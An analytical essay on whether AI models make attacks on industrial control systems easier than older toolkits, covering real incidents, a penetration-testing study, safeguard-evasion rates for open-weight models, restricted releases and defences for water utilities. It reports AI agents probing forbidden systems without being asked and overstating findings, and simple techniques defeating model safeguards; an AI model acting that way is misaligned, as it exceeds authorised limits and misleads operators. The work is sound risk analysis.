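An attacker who reuses a toolkit at a second site has to repeat part of the work its makers did for the first. The copies of Industroyer from Kyiv needed new addresses and switch numbers, and TRISIS needed new code for any other variant of the controller. An AI model works from whatever it finds and has no built-in target. In Monterrey, Claude identified the industrial gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network, and Dragos concluded that AI let the attacker adapt quickly to an unfamiliar network.

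In a laboratory test that Townsend reported, the consultancy Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios involving industrial systems they had not seen before. The models changed their approach when something blocked them. In one case they got from a compromised computer at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. No known toolkit could have done this, because each relied on people to bring it to the right place.

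A laboratory is probably easier to understand than an old plant, though. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, lists conditions that make AI hard for owners to use safely: the equipment is old, operators can observe only part of the system, some components are black boxes, and there are few opportunities to test. An attacker's AI would face most of these conditions with less information than the owner has.

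### Correcting mistakes

Industroyer's relay tool sent its messages to the wrong addresses and kept doing so until it reached the end of its list. In Monterrey, by contrast, Claude detected that parts of its program had failed and rewrote them. This ability to adapt is an advantage over a toolkit, but it depends on feedback. An office computer usually returns an error message within seconds, and trying again takes little effort. Mistakes on industrial equipment can be harder to recover from. In a test by Forescout's researchers, one of Claude's attempts destroyed their controller.

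AI also makes mistakes that a fixed program would not. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model instead of Claude. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated company network and was told which parts were off limits. The network contained no industrial equipment.

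Of the 20 people with AI, 15 made at least one attempt on a system they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, and the other group made eight. In some cases the AI went on to a forbidden part of the network without being asked. This may do no harm on an office network, but on a control network even scanning can make equipment malfunction, as scanning by some copies of Havex did. A beginner using AI may therefore be more likely than someone using a toolkit with a fixed list of targets to stop equipment by accident and reveal the intrusion.

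The AI's reports were not fully reliable either. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings that the AI group submitted, compared with about a fifth of those from testers without AI. In one case the AI reported an account takeover when it had found only a suspected weakness in a password-reset function. An attacker who believed a report like that could start the last stage of an operation without the access that stage requires.

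### Explanation and tacit knowledge

Someone who obtained a copy of Industroyer still needed a colleague to explain which switch number belonged to which breaker, or why a command had no effect. An AI model can answer such questions, and Harry Thomas of Frenos told Alspach that attackers can now get knowledge they might once have had to learn directly from an engineer.

The user still has to decide what to do with the AI's answer. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the AI told two participants that it had run out of ways to get further into the network. One accepted this and stopped. The other asked for a broader search, and the AI found another way in and reached the internal systems. A third participant noticed that an attempt was taking longer than it should and asked the AI to investigate, and it found and fixed the fault. Neither request needed much technical detail, but the third participant's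 relied on tacit knowledge from having done similar work before.

Two biology trials give some idea of how much tacit knowledge limits what AI can do for a beginner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on tasks they could do at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completion, but AI did seem to help novices start tasks and get further through the procedures. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

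Reading a controller's program is more like the computer tasks, and predicting how a particular pump will behave when it runs dry is more like the laboratory work. The parallel isn't exact, because an attacker works entirely through a computer and needs no manual skill. A beginner lacks experience of how a process responds and a place to gain it. Toolkits provide neither. AI may partly make up for the missing experience by suggesting what to look for, but it does not provide a plant to practise on.

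### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why adaptation matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented, so they show how the requirements combine and not how likely any real attack is. Suppose that a less-skilled attacker already has a motive and wants to cause planned damage. The attacker has a 0.30 chance of getting into the network, a 0.10 chance of being able to command the equipment, a 0.10 chance of understanding the process well enough, and a 0.50 chance of getting past the safety systems and operators. If all four are necessary, the chance of success is their product:

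0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0015

That is 15 successes in 10,000 attempts. A toolkit that fits the site raises the second number to 0.80 and leaves the others unchanged. AI raises the first three numbers by smaller amounts, but at every site.

| | Entry | Equipment | Process | Execution | Planned damage | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
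| Toolkit, at a site it fits | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| Toolkit, average over all sites | – | – | – | – | about 0.0020 | about 0.041 |
| AI, at any site | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | about 0.0101 | 0.135 |

At a site it fits, the toolkit makes success eight times as likely, while AI makes it almost seven times as likely at every site. If the toolkit fits only one site in twenty, the chance of success at the other nineteen remains 0.0015, so the average is (0.012 + 19 × 0.0015) ÷ 20, or about 0.0020. That is only about a third higher than with no help. With these numbers, the toolkit would have to fit about 82 percent of sites to be as useful on average as AI.

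The average matters to a defender who wants to know how many sites are at greater risk, and to an attacker who takes whatever target comes along. It is the wrong measure for an attacker who can choose a target, because someone with a toolkit would look for sites it fits, and someone who wants to attack a particular plant cares only about that plant.

A nuisance attack needs only entry and the ability to command the equipment, so the last two numbers don't apply. The unaided chance of success is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, twenty times the chance of planned damage. The toolkit raises this to 0.24 where it fits and to about 0.041 on average, and AI raises it to 0.135. Per hundred attempts, AI adds about ten successful nuisance attacks but less than one case of planned damage. If the real numbers are similar, most of the extra incidents AI causes will be minor.

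When the owner has left a controller open to the internet, as at many of the water utilities that attackers hit in July, an attacker's chance of getting in is already close to 1, so AI can hardly increase it.

Attackers can also combine the two. A toolkit used with AI at a site it fits gives 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.027, more than either achieves alone. Something similar is already happening with office networks. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) reports that CISA has published a guide to defending against ready-made frameworks that use AI to find flaws and break into networks. Incidents have affected government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The frameworks target known flaws and weak configurations, so they mainly help with the early stages of an attack, but they show that AI help can be packaged as a toolkit.

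### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance of success for nine types of attack in a similar way, and they ask for each estimate on the assumption that the previous step worked. Multiplying separate averages would wrongly treat the steps as independent.

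Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all attackers are fairly capable, with a 0.50 chance of entry and a 0.20 chance of commanding the equipment once inside. The other half have a 0.10 chance of entry and cannot command the equipment. The averages are 0.30 and 0.10, as before, and their product is 0.03. But the capable half have a 0.10 chance of completing both steps and the other half have none, so the true average is 0.05. The product is too low because it treats the steps as independent, when people who are good at one tend to be good at the next. Sites have a similar pattern, because an owner who neglects passwords probably neglects monitoring too.

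The way an attacker carries out one step can also make later steps less likely to succeed. An attacker who enters noisily may alert the staff and be less likely to succeed at the end. Or an AI model may mistake one pump for another early on, and every later command will then work but on the wrong pump.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. If they were, an attacker with AI who tried 100 sites would have a 64 percent chance of causing planned damage at least once, compared with 14 percent for an attacker without help. But attackers who use the same model may tend to try the same things. Of the 13 people in the study by Yu and colleagues who reached the internal network with AI, 12 first got in through the same application. The only AI user who tried a certain gateway failed, while two people without AI got in through it. An attacker who used one model at 100 sites might succeed wherever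 a certain weakness exists and fail almost everywhere else.

The product also does not measure how often people attempt attacks. Murray and colleagues treat the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage from each success as separate factors, and no single factor accounts for most of the added risk across their nine scenarios. A small change in motive could matter more than any of the improvements in the table.

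### What the 2020 forecast got right

Cary and Cebul predicted in November 2020 that machine learning would help advanced attackers but "not improve the operations of less sophisticated attackers". They were referring specifically to models of an industrial process, the first of three uses of machine learning that they considered. Later events do not necessarily disprove the prediction, because they were writing two years before ChatGPT about a different kind of AI.

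Researchers had trained such a model on past readings and commands from a water treatment test plant's historian. A second program then tried random combinations of settings on the model to find which would overflow a tank fastest. It found 27 attacks, and further tests showed that such attacks also worked on the test plant itself. Cary and Cebul point out that the test plant focused on computer systems and lacked mechanical safeguards that might have prevented damage.

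The second use was faking sensor readings. Researchers trained two programs against each other, one producing false readings and the other trying to detect them, until the false readings no longer set off an alarm. In tests on a water plant and a gas pipeline, the controllers responded to the false readings by making harmful changes. The method was limited to the machinery that one controller ran, and a more sensitive alarm might have defeated it.

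The third use was against the software that detects abnormal behaviour. An attacker could feed it data that hid a conventional attack, or cause so many false alarms that staff stopped paying attention.

All three required the attacker to collect data from the target and train a specialised model on it. None of these models could write a program or answer a question. Thapa and colleagues distinguish such narrow AI from general-purpose models, which can adapt to what they are given, combine different sources of information and use other software. Cary and Cebul thought machine learning would increase the technical skill an attack required, which was reasonable for the systems they described.

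They gave several reasons why only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit, and these have aged differently:

- Attackers would still have to write code for the many proprietary protocols that industrial machines use. This reason is much weaker now, because AI can write scripts for well-documented equipment. It may still hold for obscure protocols.
- They would have to steal data from the historian or the industrial network. AI has helped attackers steal data from office networks on a large scale, but the attacker in Monterrey never reached the industrial one.
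- They would have to put the malicious code in the right places. The Booz Allen test suggests that AI can do at least some of this at an unfamiliar site, though no known attacker has shown it.
- They would still need industrial expertise. This reason stands best. AI can supply general engineering knowledge and interpret documents, but an attacker who wants a planned result has to know whether the interpretation is right.

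No publicly documented attack seems to have used any of the three methods, so the forecast has not been tested for the technology it addressed. It would be wrong about AI in general, because general-purpose models have clearly improved what less-skilled attackers can do on office networks. Nothing has yet contradicted it for attacks planned to cause physical damage.

General-purpose AI may also weaken the forecast indirectly, because current systems could write much of the code for training a model of a plant, which would once have required a specialist. The attacker would still need the plant's data and would still not know which safeguards the plant model lacked.

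### Does AI help novices or experts more?

Some people in the industry, such as Doc McConnell, think AI mainly makes existing attackers faster. WaterISAC agrees that AI speeds up existing techniques instead of creating new ones, but thinks this lowers the barrier to entry. The review by Thapa and colleagues lists both lower costs for attackers and a larger pool of attackers, but because it is qualitative, it can't show which effect is larger.

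The penetration testing study provides some of the best evidence on people who already have skills. Participants earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, and more for serious ones. They averaged 65.95 points with AI and 26.75 without it, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with AI reached the internal network, compared with three without it.

AI seems to have helped the middle of the group more than the top. The median score rose from 13 to 56.5 with AI, but the highest score, 158, belonged to someone who worked without it, while the best score with AI was 135. This fits the view that AI reduces differences between people. It is weak evidence about novices, though, because only two of the 40 participants were in the lowest category of experience, and even they had done practical projects. The researchers also did not report gains separately for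 each level of experience.

The study included one run of the AI by itself, which is roughly what a complete beginner would get by giving it the task and waiting. It scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application that yielded many findings but led nowhere, whereas one participant had told the AI to leave the same application and try another. So experienced people contributed judgment about where to direct the AI. It is uncertain how long that judgment will be needed, because this was a single run with one model, and stronger models have since completed AISI's hardest simulated office network without help.

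In RAND's trial, AI likewise helped novices more than experienced people on the easiest attack. Murray and colleagues, however, found that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased risk most for phishing by amateurs. But they had excluded amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic before they began, and both of their infrastructure scenarios involve attackers at the second-highest of five levels. Their models therefore can't show whether AI lets amateurs attack a power plant. Most of the estimates also came from an AI model playing various experts, and the researchers call the results illustrative.

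Which attackers AI helps more can also depend on whether one measures relative or absolute gains. Suppose a skilled group has chances of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60, invented like the earlier numbers. Its chance of causing planned damage is 0.216. If AI raises the first three numbers to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, that chance rises to about 0.308. The group becomes only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, whereas the less-skilled attacker in the earlier example became almost seven times as likely. Yet the skilled group gains about nine successes per hundred attempts, while the less-skilled attacker gains less than one per hundred. Less-skilled attackers would have to make about eleven attempts for every attempt by a skilled group before AI added as many successes among them.

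Speed is another reason to think AI helps experts more than less-skilled attackers. If a skilled group can prepare an attack in half the time, it can attempt twice as many in a year, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A less-skilled attacker also saves time, but most of the extra attempts will fail.

Novices probably gain proportionally more from AI than skilled groups do, particularly in breaking into networks and causing a nuisance, where AI supplies most of what they lack. Skilled groups probably gain more when the goal is planned damage, because they already have the process knowledge and test equipment that AI does not provide. The claim that AI "mainly makes skilled groups faster" is fair for planned damage but not for break-ins and nuisance attacks.

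### The case for the analogy and the case against it

Toolkits are a useful precedent because people have already predicted that they would let less-skilled attackers carry out industrial attacks, and were wrong about the timing, though not necessarily about the principle. They overlooked the need to understand a plant's physical process and the difficulty of practising an attack. People often overlook the same things about AI today when they predict explosions and poisoned water from evidence about network intrusions and device scripts. An attacker using AI, like one using a toolkit, gets few attempts at a real plant, faces the same staff and safety equipment, and needs the same motive.

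However, the record of toolkits mostly shows what happens when knowledge comes in a fixed form. A leaked copy of TRISIS was of little use to a beginner, partly because it suited one variant of one product and came with nobody to adapt or explain it. AI can do both to some extent. If toolkits spread slowly mainly because each new site required more work, AI removes part of that obstacle, and their history is a poor guide to how AI-assisted attacks will spread.

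A more radical objection is that a toolkit is the wrong comparison. AI can write new tools, so using it is more like hiring a cheap, fast engineer who has read all the manuals than like finding someone else's malware. We could not predict what would happen if every intruder had such an engineer by counting industrial malware.

This is the best argument against the analogy, and it is largely right about the ability to communicate with equipment. But an engineer who has never seen the plant would want to look around and test things, and would need a client who could notice bad advice. Some of the attackers who used toolkits also had engineers and still made mistakes. Sandworm had substation specialists but sent its relay commands to the wrong addresses, and the group behind TRISIS, supported by a research institute, shut down the plant by accident. These failures came from trying to control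 a physical process remotely with few chances to test, and had little to do with whether the software was fixed or adaptable. An attacker with AI has to work under the same conditions.

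## Is AI capability easier to withhold than an attack toolkit?

Less-skilled attackers can benefit from a toolkit or an AI model only if they can get access to it. The states that built Industroyer and PIPEDREAM controlled them by keeping them secret. That secrecy ends when someone leaks, discovers or uses a toolkit. An attack leaves copies on the victim's computers, where investigators can find them. Once the code is public, as with TRISIS, its makers cannot recall it or see who runs it.

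A hosted AI model runs on the developer's own computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can sell access to millions of people without giving any of them a copy, and can see what they ask the model to do. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight model resembles leaked code in this respect, but its owner released it deliberately and in working order.

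| | State toolkit | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Its makers and anyone they choose | Customers the developer accepts | Anyone |
| What keeps it from attackers | Secrecy | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Very little after release |
| What the owner can see | Its own operations | Requests to its own service | Nothing on other people's computers |
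| How the owner loses control | Use, discovery or a leak | Theft of the weights | Publication |

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens, and the company suspended Fable 5. One day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which nobody can withdraw in this way.

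### Refusals, filters and restricted release

Developers of hosted models combine several measures against misuse. They train the model to decline harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, because a series of requests can look harmful even when each one looks innocent, and they ban users. For their strongest cyber models, they also limit who gets access.

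In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It described the model as the first able to build sophisticated, complete cyber exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them to everyone.

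*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and a model that resists simple techniques may still fail against a patient attacker. But others have found similar weaknesses in open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. AISI says safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

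Hosted safeguards have worked less well against real attackers than in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic banned the accounts in the Mexican campaign only after Claude had run thousands of commands, and most of the banned users whom Guru and colleagues studied had already used it to develop malware. Monitoring often stops people only after the model has helped them. AI providers still have more control than the makers of a leaked toolkit, because a banned attacker loses access to the model and leaves a record that investigators can use.

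Requests about industrial equipment are probably especially hard to filter. An engineer who has inherited an undocumented controller program may ask an AI model which instructions keep the process safe. An attacker with a stolen copy of the program would ask the same question, and a filter couldn't tell from the text which of them was asking. Blocking all such questions would make the model much less useful to engineers. Requests for help breaking into a network are easier to recognise, but attackers may already be inside the network by the time they need help understanding the process.

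Anthropic has concluded that its filters are not good enough for stronger models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. The admission is fairly credible because it goes against the company's immediate commercial interest. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that responsible practices help a company attract staff and sometimes customers.

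The six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline is a separate measure. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that Anthropic postponed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better. A thief who copied the weights of a hosted model could run it without the company's filters or monitoring. The Shadow Brokers' release of EternalBlue showed how quickly a closely held capability can spread once its owner loses control of it.

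Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. That is a good argument for safeguards on hosted models, but one developer's safeguards don't apply to another's model. Unlike a toolkit with one owner, a general AI capability soon has many owners. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, so attackers could use another developer's model if one of them held back its own.

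### How long does withholding last?

Open-weight models have recently reached the cyber ability of the best closed models after several months. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests:

- AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models and found it four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a finding that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
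- On general ability, the gap is shorter for the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has begun to grow again. New releases also follow one another quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June, though well below the strongest closed American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

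Mythos Preview shows more directly how much time a restricted release can gain. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar because it can also build complete exploits by itself. It may not do this as well. A lag of six or seven months, on Epoch AI's measure, would put GLM-5.3 level with models older than Mythos Preview, so it had probably not quite caught up. Either way, the delay was months rather than years.

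All these estimates are for general or cyber ability. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for industrial attacks, which could be longer. In the Frenos test, the best open-weight model was far behind the three best models at planning attacks. But in CritBench, specialised tools let open-weight models do most of the live tasks. If the cyber lag also applied to industrial attacks, an open-weight model would match the May 2026 version of Mythos Preview around the end of the year. That version sometimes completed AISI's simulated industrial attack. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump.

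The cost of using a given level of AI ability also falls during the delay before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls to about a quarter of its initial level in six or seven months.

The saving varied widely in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On another set, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on short tasks but considerably worse on a simulated company network, so an attacker could not simply replace Opus 4.5 with it in a long operation.

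Lower costs matter most to an attacker with many targets, who can let a model fail at most of them. They matter less to someone planning a single act of sabotage, because a copy of the plant's equipment would probably cost far more than the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. An attacker could run such a model without renting a server, whose owner might notice the misuse.

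TRISIS became available within about a week of the first public reports on it, much sooner than the six or seven months open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview. Nobody outside the responsible groups is known to have used TRISIS in the nine years since its code became public, or Industroyer in ten years. Those figures measure use rather than availability, so they don't show that toolkits were easier to withhold than AI capability. TRISIS went unused for reasons other than lack of access, such as its dependence on one variant of one product.

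The equivalent question for AI is how long after its release an open-weight model leads to serious new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, he had written that there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October made him more nervous, and he conceded that "fine" may understate the turbulence and expense ahead. He still thinks that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm.

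TRISIS supports Lambert on that last point, since having the code did not give anyone a plant to attack or an understanding of its process. But a few months is too short a time to show that open-weight models will go unused in the same way. People already use them for ordinary work and can direct them at any target, whereas TRISIS had no legitimate use except research. We should therefore expect attackers to try open-weight models much sooner than they tried to reuse industrial toolkits, if they ever did, but we should not assume that they will cause physical damage.

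### A head start for defenders

If withholding an AI model only delays attackers, its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that must repair it. Developers could therefore give trusted defenders the model first, let them repair as many flaws as possible, and release it more widely later, an approach policy researchers call differential access. By the time attackers get a similar model, defenders should have repaired the easiest flaws.

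Project Glasswing is the best evidence that the first part works. Fasano and colleagues report that its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. This doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevented, because that depends on how many flaws the owners repaired and how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that restricting the strongest models no longer matters much. It cited a call to action from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The newsletter took the agencies to believe that nobody can now reserve powerful offensive abilities for people with good intentions. This is true of any ability that open-weight models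 already have. But the debate is not moot, because each time a developer builds a stronger closed model, it can let defenders use it first.

A more serious difficulty is that fixing a flaw doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox. The model used published security fixes to produce working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If that cost also fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about $77.

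Mozilla can send Firefox users an update within weeks. Industrial sites usually take much longer to install updates, and some old equipment will never receive one. A defender who finds a flaw in a controller and publishes the fix may therefore help well-staffed plants while making the others easier to attack. Keeping the flaw secret is also a poor solution, since a later model may find it. Manufacturers could use the head start to tell their customers privately and arrange temporary protection before publishing, but only if they know who their customers are and can reach them.

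Small utilities are especially unlikely to benefit directly from early access. A town with two operators for water and wastewater has nobody to run an advanced AI model or check the flaws it reports. A six-month lead in finding software flaws would not have protected the towns hit in July 2026 either, because the attackers did not need an undiscovered flaw. Early access would be more useful to equipment manufacturers, contractors and public agencies that serve many utilities at once, provided somebody also pays for the work at each site.

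Restrictions also burden people with legitimate reasons to study attacks. Researchers have to prove who they are, wait for approval and accept refusals when a harmless test resembles misuse. This is probably easier for an established security company than for an independent researcher. If the United States again limited a model to its own citizens, as it did in June, it would shut out foreign researchers, while attackers could still use open-weight models. ESET, which discovered Industroyer, is Slovak, and Polish investigators reconstructed the attacks on Poland's energy sector.

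Open-weight models offer such researchers an alternative, and AISI and Fasano and colleagues both acknowledge that these models benefit defenders. A plant can run one on its own computers without sending network drawings or controller programs to an AI company, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model mid-project. These considerable advantages for an industrial site come from the same lack of developer control that makes the models useful to attackers.

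## What protects industrial sites if attackers need less skill?

The best defence depends partly on how the ability to attack industrial equipment spreads. If it spreads as finished toolkits, many attackers will use copies of the same software, so defenders can study one copy and tell everyone else what to look for. After the Saudi attack, for example, researchers analysed TRISIS and released free tools for detecting it. Industrial malware is also rare enough that a few analysts can track it and the groups behind it. Defenders can also tell from a toolkit who is at risk. TRISIS worked against one variant of one safety controller, so owners of other equipment were at less risk from it.

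These advantages shrink if the ability spreads as general assistance from AI. Each attacker can have a different script, and can use an AI model to rewrite it when a security product recognises it. A signature, the pattern these products use to identify known malware, then works only until the next revision. Unusual equipment also protects a site less. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Alspach that operators can no longer rely on the obscurity of their systems. If attackers can quickly learn about any controller they find, every weakly protected site is a possible target.

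So far the toolkits have hardly spread, and the attackers who disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 needed neither a toolkit nor AI. Defenders can act without settling which model is right, because several measures make a site harder to attack whatever tool the attacker has.

### Making the five requirements hard again

When a controller is exposed and still has its factory password, attackers can skip most of the first two requirements for an industrial attack. The table shows which requirements each measure makes attackers meet again.

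| Measure | Requirement restored | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Entry to the network | Getting in through the office network or a contractor |
| Replacing default passwords | Entry, and ability to communicate with the equipment | Using a stolen password, or attacking a device too old to have one |
| Separating IT from OT | Entry to the network | Misusing a connection the plant still needs |
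| Monitoring the OT network | Execution, and indirectly process knowledge | Finishing the attack before anyone responds |
| Manual operation | Execution | Causing damage before staff take over |
| Safety devices with no network connection | Process knowledge and execution | Stopping the plant without endangering it |

A site can separate information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT) and still give the office its data. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend one-way gateways for the historian database. These gateways let readings leave the control network but let nothing back in, so an intruder on an office computer cannot use them to send a command to a pump.

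Some controllers also have a physical switch, which the FBI and CISA advise keeping in the "run" position except when engineers are loading software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An attacker then can't replace the program unless someone at the site turns the switch, though ordinary operating commands may still get through.

Monitoring changes more than any other protective measure if attackers use AI. Because AI-written scripts can pass for legitimate tools, the five agencies advise owners to look for odd behaviour as well as suspicious software. Such behaviour includes commands from a computer that engineers don't use, changes at night or without a work order, and connections from countries where no contractor is based. These signs are the same whether an expert or an AI model wrote the script. Monitoring also makes it riskier for attackers to learn how the plant works, because exploring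 the control network creates traffic that someone may notice.

If a plant has a safety device with no network connection, such as a pressure relief valve, an attacker who wants to cause damage has to know the valve is there and find a kind of damage it won't prevent. The valve also protects the plant if an attacker who doesn't understand the process creates dangerous pressure by accident.

None of these measures removes a motive, though an attacker looking for publicity gains less if the town's water keeps running.

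Safeguards that act late in an attack are valuable because they help against both toolkits and AI. In the earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, an attacker had a 0.0101 chance of causing the planned damage with AI and a 0.012 chance with a well-fitting toolkit. Both figures assume a 0.50 chance of getting past the safety systems and operators. If better safeguards reduce that chance to 0.10, both figures fall to a fifth, about 0.0020 and 0.0024. The defender doesn't need to know which kind of help the attacker had to get this benefit.

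Disconnecting a controller does more against nuisance attacks. Entry to an exposed controller is almost certain, so an attacker with AI succeeds if they can command the equipment, which has a 0.30 chance in the example. Taking the controller off the internet lowers the chance of entry to 0.45 and the chance of success to 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. An attacker without AI had a 0.10 chance at the exposed site, so on these numbers disconnection alone would not fully offset AI's help.

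The agencies described AI-written attack scripts as a new development, but the measures they recommended in August 2026 were mostly familiar. They told owners to list their controllers, install security updates, remove controllers from the internet, strengthen access controls and monitor for unauthorised activity. This advice is reasonable because the scripts depended on known weaknesses. In Willson (2026), *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, former CISA official Michael Garcia said the protections missing in the July attacks were "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades".

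Dragos adds that monitoring matters because AI shortens the time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the control network, leaving defenders less time to react. A large company with security staff should probably set up monitoring now. A small utility with an exposed controller would gain more from first disconnecting it from the internet and setting a password, because monitoring is of little use if nobody reads the alerts.

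### Why small utilities have not done this already

In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article, Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky write that about 80 percent of American water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. That figure comes from a senator's press release, so it is only a rough guide. They also count about 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, compared with roughly 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized ones.

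Braham, one of the Minnesota towns attacked in July, disconnected its treatment plant from the internet after the attack. The two people in its public works department now have to be inside the plant to change anything, the mayor explained in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Remote access helps a town like this manage with too few staff, so the seemingly simple step of removing it adds work. Hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain Braham's budget, which depends on state aid that has stayed flat while costs have risen.

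Security updates are also difficult because operators often cannot stop their equipment to install them, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. The five agencies advise owners to test every update in a separate environment first. A small town is unlikely to have a spare controller and pump for testing, and a faulty update could interrupt the water supply just as an attack could.

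Some owners also don't know that they need to act, because a contractor's modem or remote access may be missing from their records. Thomas told Cybersecurity Dive that one such connection could bypass several layers of defence. A utility has to find every connection before it can close the dangerous ones, and it may need help from the contractor who installed them. A contractor who set up many plants in the same way could correct the same mistake at all of them, if somebody paid for the visits.

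Utilities may also get less help from the federal government. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) quotes a security researcher who thinks recent federal cuts to cybersecurity resources and uncertainty about grants leave communities more vulnerable.

### Rules without money, and money without rules

The United States has no general cybersecurity requirements for water utilities. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to create some by issuing a memo that reinterpreted existing regulations. States and industry groups challenged it in court, and the agency withdrew it. Kramer and his co-authors write that the EPA can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and order utilities to fix critical flaws in an emergency, but that many of the smallest systems fall outside its authority.

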